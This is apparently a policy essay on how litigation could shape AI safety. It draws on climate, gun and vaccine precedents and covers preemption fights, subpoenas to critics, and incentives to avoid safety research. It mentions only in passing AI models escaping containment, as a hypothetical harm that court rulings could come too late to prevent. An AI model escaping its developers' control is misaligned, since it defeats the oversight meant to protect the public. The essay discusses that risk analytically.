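Climate plaintiffs can use attribution science, which estimates how much of a loss comes from one company's emissions. One study that Setzer and Higham cite put the heat-related losses from Chevron's emissions between 1991 and 2020 at $791 billion to $3.6 trillion. AI plaintiffs often have better evidence about harm that has already happened, such as chat logs. Incident records can also show that a company should have foreseen a danger.

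A judge can't determine from records of AI incidents how much risk the next model adds. Climate scientists can estimate the effect of another billion tons of carbon dioxide because the warming is roughly proportional to the total emitted, whoever emits it. Nobody knows of a similar relationship between a model's capabilities and the chance of a catastrophe.

Climate plaintiffs also benefit from a goal that nearly every government accepted in the Paris Agreement of 2015. The closest equivalents in AI are the safety frameworks in which developers list the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards those require. Each company writes its own framework, so plaintiffs have no common standard to cite. Shell got the order against it overturned because experts couldn't agree on one company's share of the emissions cuts, even though governments had agreed on a temperature goal. AI plaintiffs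 don't have an agreed goal from which to work out a company's share. The *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts write with the backing of some 30 governments, summarizes the evidence much as the UN's climate panel does, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

The EU's AI Act is the strongest substitute because it is binding. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties, and the Act gives members of the public no right to sue a developer for breaking them. Plaintiffs could still cite the Act in a national court as evidence of what a careful developer does, as Milieudefensie did with UN guidelines on business and human rights.

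The AI Act could also protect developers. In March 2026 Germany's highest civil court dismissed climate suits against BMW and Mercedes, partly on the grounds that legislation already regulated transport emissions in detail and judges shouldn't forbid what it allowed. A developer that complied with the Act would make the same argument.

Human-rights duties probably carry over best, since they don't depend on climate law. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a garbage dump. An expert report had warned officials of the danger two years earlier. After an AI disaster, expert reports could likewise show that officials had been warned. To win a case before a disaster, plaintiffs would have to show that the danger was well established, and AI researchers disagree much more about catastrophe than climate scientists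 do about warming.

### Can courts act in time?

Final rulings in climate cases have taken anywhere from about a year to almost ten. The last column shows how much the industry's computing capacity would grow in that time at 2.5-fold a year. It is only an illustration, since growth that fast may not last:

| Case | Time to final ruling | Growth in AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| *Neubauer v. Germany* | 13 months | 3 times |
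| *Held v. Montana* | Almost 5 years | 80 times |
| *Urgenda* | 6 years | 250 times |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | 7 years and 5 months | 900 times |
| *Lliuya v. RWE* | 9 and a half years | 6,000 times |

Boulder's climate lawsuit has gone more than eight years without a trial. Such a delay would do more damage in an AI case. A late climate ruling can still help, because every ton of carbon dioxide avoided reduces warming a little, but a ruling that requires better containment of AI models would not help the victims of a model that has already escaped.

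AI plaintiffs could move faster than the early climate plaintiffs by relying on their precedents, and a judge can grant a temporary order before the final ruling. An order about how a developer tests its models would outlast any particular model. But a ten-year campaign to establish a new legal duty is hard to fit to the pace of AI development. The German case is the only one in the table fast enough to be a useful example. It succeeded because Germany's constitution already protected the environment for future generations and its government had accepted a temperature goal. No government has set a comparable limit on the risk from AI, so plaintiffs hoping to repeat that success would have to wait for legislators to act first.

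## How litigation can backfire

A suit that takes ten years may change nothing, but some suits could leave the public less safe than if nobody had sued. This table ranks six ways that could happen by the strength of the evidence, not by how much damage each would do:

| Risk | Outside AI | In AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators shield the industry from suits | Guns, websites, vaccines | Many proposals, a few narrow state defenses |
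| Companies use the courts against critics | Common | OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits in 2025 |
| A weak case sets a bad precedent | Clear examples on standing | No major appeals ruling against plaintiffs yet |
| Companies stop studying or recording dangers | Google and Meta | Mainly vaguer accounts of training data |
| Safety money goes to the wrong risks | Hospitals | No direct evidence |
| Development concentrates or moves away | Vaccines | Little evidence |

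### Immunity from suits

In the late 1990s about 30 cities and counties, encouraged by the tobacco suits, sued gun companies over the public cost of shootings. The National Rifle Association lobbied for protection, and most states passed immunity laws. In 2005 Congress barred most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products, and ordered judges to dismiss pending cases.

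A single trial ruling against an internet company prompted Congress to protect the industry. In 1995 a New York judge held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libelous post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Within a year, Congress passed Section 230 so that companies wouldn't be punished for removing offensive material.

Vaccine makers had a better case for protection. They faced nine suits over whooping-cough vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress protected vaccine makers from many claims, but it also created a fund that pays injured people without proof of fault. AI developers might get similar protection without having to pay for a fund.

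Laws that shield an industry from lawsuits usually still allow some suits. Gun companies can still be liable if they knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception, together with Connecticut's consumer protection law, to get $73 million from Remington's insurers in 2022. The states' consumer protection suits against OpenAI might likewise survive a law that blocked injury suits.

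### Federal preemption and state shields

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the federal government to challenge state AI laws in court instead. A January 2026 memo from the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force with that as its "sole responsibility". The order has limited force. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War*, by a law firm, explains that executive orders don't preempt state law on their own and that the Task Force's legal theories are fragile or untested. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must also identify a law and refer it before the Task Force can have much effect. (A newer group at the department has a different job, which Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to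 police AI misuse*, describes as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.)

The main federal target has been a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a mortgage or a job. xAI sued over it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit two weeks later. The department argued that the law forced companies to prevent unintentional racial disparities but allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity. It is unclear whether the Task Force was responsible for this move. Axios asked but got no answer (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026), and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the announcement didn't mention the Task Force.

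Colorado gave way without a court ruling on the law. It agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being, and legislators then replaced it. According to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), the new version dropped mandatory bias audits and was meant to address the concerns in xAI's suit. Colorado politicians had been trying to soften the law since 2024, so the suit only partly explains the change. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that federal officials were still citing the repealed law in July.

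None of this blocks a case like Garcia's, because she relied on general laws about defective products and negligence, but Congress could. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the plan did too little. Most injury suits would probably survive the draft's wording, because negligence law doesn't target AI. A developer could more plausibly argue that the bill blocks Florida's request for a judge to restrict new models.

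*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger Senate draft that would let the federal government block models, give AI companies a duty of care, and override state AI laws. A single clause in such a bill could decide whether federal approval of a model ends the right to sue over it. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a patient couldn't sue over a catheter that burst in his artery, because federal regulators had approved it and the statute stopped states from adding requirements. A year later it let a musician who had lost her arm sue a drug maker, although regulators had approved the drug's label, because the drug law had no such clause.

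Some states have also considered shielding developers from liability. California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, originally offered legal protection to developers that passed private certification. Fathom, a nonprofit where Dean Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. Ball's similar proposal covers only tort claims over customers' misuse of a model, not claims under consumer protection or civil rights law. If certified under his plan, OpenAI could probably defeat a suit like the one over Tumbler Ridge, but not suits by the attorneys general. A 2026 Illinois bill would go further for the worst disasters, such as those causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers that publish safety reports would not be liable for these unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it.

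Lawsuits are only one cause of these proposals, which mostly respond to state regulation. Lawsuits have also helped produce laws that make suing easier, as in California. The politics may not favor developers either, since the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously and Democrats take control of Congress in January. Developers are more likely to get protection as part of a bargain than unconditionally. Congress can then trade relief from the threat of lawsuits for mandatory testing, which might benefit the public, though not families who lose their claims.

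### Legal pressure on critics

Musk's suit gave OpenAI the power to demand documents from people who weren't parties to it. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, most of which had criticized its restructuring. A sheriff's deputy served one subpoena at the home of Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws. OpenAI asked for his private messages about a California safety bill.

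OpenAI said it wanted to learn whether Musk was funding its critics. It had some basis for asking Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the restructuring. But OpenAI also demanded messages about a state bill, which had little to do with that question. The Midas Project, a very small watchdog group, also got a subpoena, and its founder said insurers then refused to cover the group. The tactic also hurt OpenAI. Calvin described the subpoena publicly, a senior OpenAI employee criticized it, and the bill became law.

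Most states have laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are meant to punish people for speaking out. In California, a defendant can file a motion asking a judge to strike such a claim early. Discovery normally stops while the judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, and a defendant who wins the motion recovers legal fees. X, Musk's social media company, lost a case this way in 2024 after suing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose chatbot tests Florida now cites against OpenAI. Appeals judges seemed skeptical of X's attempt to revive the case. One doubted that nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

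Anti-SLAPP laws mainly cover claims, not subpoenas, so a nonprofit that receives a subpoena has to negotiate or ask a judge to cancel it, usually at its own expense. It can argue that the First Amendment protects its internal campaign messages, as the Ninth Circuit held in 2010 for opponents of same-sex marriage. Legislators could help by making companies pay the costs of nonprofits that defeat overly broad subpoenas.

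### Bad precedents

The hardest precedents for the Oregon teacher, *Lujan* and *Clapper*, came from suits that advocacy groups brought and lost. Every federal plaintiff who fears a future harm now has to deal with those rulings. A more cautious strategy might only have delayed them, because the justices could have reached the same view in someone else's case.

The damage from a defeat depends on which court rules and who can reverse the ruling. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost after offering almost no evidence of market dilution, but a trial ruling leaves other authors free to bring better evidence. An appeals court ruling that training is fair use would bind lower courts in its region, though Congress could change the law. The worst result would be a Supreme Court ruling that fully protects a chatbot's words as speech. No legislature could reverse it, and it would limit regulators as well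 as injured families.

The nonprofits suing to freeze frontier AI avoid federal standing rules by filing in California state court, but they risk setting an unfavorable precedent. If a California appeals court published a ruling that judges shouldn't decide how capable models may become, trial judges across the state would have to follow it. Developers would then cite it against much narrower requests, such as an order for outside testing. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* shows in its headline that lawyers already doubted such suits in September.

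Advocates can't prevent bad precedents by not suing, since anyone can file a case. Two men with no major organization behind them brought the collider suit. Developers have the same problem. The first appeals ruling on AI training and fair use went against them because the defendant, Ross, had copied from a direct competitor. A group with a strong case therefore has a reason to file before someone else files a weak one.

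### Suits against safety measures

Developers also sue to change policy, and a win for them can weaken regulators in many states at once. xAI is challenging a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, finding that xAI hadn't shown it would probably win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule that the law was constitutional.

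The test Bernal used matters for other disclosure laws. Courts are lenient when a state requires purely factual statements in advertising. In excerpts from the opinion published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Bernal leaned toward a stricter test, under which a law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He still thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. xAI appealed, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* summarizes the state's defense.

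In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably couldn't make X, one of Musk's companies, report how it defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because that forced the company to speak on controversial subjects. The state later agreed not to enforce those parts of the law. A list of datasets is closer to plain fact than a definition of hate speech is, and a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk is somewhere in between. A broad ruling for xAI could therefore endanger the laws that require published safety plans.

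xAI has had more success in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that produce realistic fake nudes of real people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* puts the penalty at $500,000 per violation. The company sued days before the ban took effect on August 1, 2026, and the Justice Department supported it in a brief (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue. In Klasfeld (2026), *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, he describes the law as passed "democratically and nearly unanimously". On October 2 an appeals court put it on hold anyway, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The law had been in force for two months, and no court had decided whether it was constitutional.

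Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon show that a developer's suit can also expand the government's power. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a California federal court ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation. In September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by 2 votes to 1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Every developer that updates its models has that ability. If the ruling survives Anthropic's request for a rehearing, officials could use it against a company that insists on safety limits.

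Customers can also sue over safety measures. AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google in September over a public commitment to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They call it an illegal agreement, and Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. Even if the suit fails, it may discourage companies from coordinating on safety. Ball had warned that sharing safety information could break antitrust law and suggested that a government or private body act as an intermediary.

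These plaintiffs didn't need safety advocates to sue first, so their suits are only a weak reason for advocates to avoid bringing cases. The suits are, however, a reason to fund the defense of good laws.

### Companies that stop looking for danger

Internal research can become a plaintiff's best evidence, so a company may stop doing it or stop writing it down. Google is the clearest example of a company limiting its written record. In 2008, while it faced legal and regulatory scrutiny, its leaders told employees to be careful what they wrote and made deletion the default for internal chat messages. The policy hurt Google in a 2023 antitrust trial, which it lost after the judge let jurors assume that the deleted chats would have been unfavorable to it.

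Meta's record is a closer parallel to AI safety. In 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to reduce its liability. She ordered the company to hand over related messages, because attorney-client privilege doesn't cover advice that furthers a crime or fraud. In 2020 Meta had ended a study in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. It said the method was flawed. Lawsuits are harder to blame for that decision, since most of the child-safety suits came later and bad publicity can discourage research even when nobody is suing.

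There is little evidence on whether lawsuits make AI developers disclose less. Meta became vaguer about Llama's training data around the time authors sued it. But two months after the Raine family sued OpenAI, the company published its estimate of how many users discuss suicide, even though plaintiffs were bound to cite the figure in later complaints.

Attorney-client privilege covers requests for legal advice but not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer on a test report doesn't make the results secret. Lawmakers have created limited safe harbors elsewhere. A federal rule of evidence stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove fault, and a 2005 law protects certain reports that hospitals make about medical errors. A Texas AI law passed in 2025 similarly gives a defense to companies that discover their own violations through testing, but only against claims under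 that law.

A safe harbor may not be enough to make a company investigate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. Victims would recover only half of that, but a jury would award $150 million if documents proved that the company knew. A reliable study costs $2 million, and fixing the flaw costs $60 million. The company's expected costs, in millions of dollars, depend on the legal rule:

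| Choice | Research is evidence | Research is protected | Deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't study | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Study and fix | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Study and don't fix | 32 | 12 | 32 |

Protecting the research means the company is no longer penalized for knowing about the flaw, but it still saves money by not looking. It studies and fixes the flaw only under the third rule. Negligence law already addresses part of this problem, since a company can be liable for dangers it should have discovered. A legal duty to test would address more of it, because plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove why the company failed to look.

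### Money spent on the wrong risks

Liability gives companies a reason to reduce the harms that cost them most in court. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on either better teen accounts or better containment. The teen accounts would save it $30 million in judgments. Containment would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $100 million to society. But if the company expects to pay only $6 billion after such a catastrophe, containment saves it just $600,000, so it chooses the teen accounts.

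The best evidence that litigation can backfire comes from medicine. In 1996 the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared elderly heart patients in states that had and hadn't limited malpractice liability. Direct limits on liability cut hospital spending by 5% to 9% without noticeably increasing deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering care that protected them from lawsuits more than it helped patients.

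The changes AI companies made after being sued fit this pattern, since they mostly concern teenagers and suicide. But nobody has shown that the money for these changes came from work on preventing catastrophes. Without the lawsuits, a developer might have spent it on faster chips. Diverting staff is a more serious risk because researchers are scarce, and one who spends six months on age prediction can't spend them testing whether a model will escape. Some work, such as monitoring for dangerous conversations and training models not to flatter users, helps with both kinds of harm.

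### Fewer developers, or developers elsewhere

Lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine left only one American manufacturer, and high legal costs or licensing fees could drive smaller AI companies out of business too. The effect on frontier companies should be modest, because a company with enough money for a frontier training run can usually pay for lawyers.

Developers have moved data centers to friendlier places, but moving training abroad would do less to protect them from injury suits. If a chatbot harms someone in California, a court there can usually hear the case no matter where the company trained the model. A foreign developer that only publishes its model for anyone to download is much harder to sue, and it would gain customers if lawsuits made American chatbots more expensive or more restrictive.
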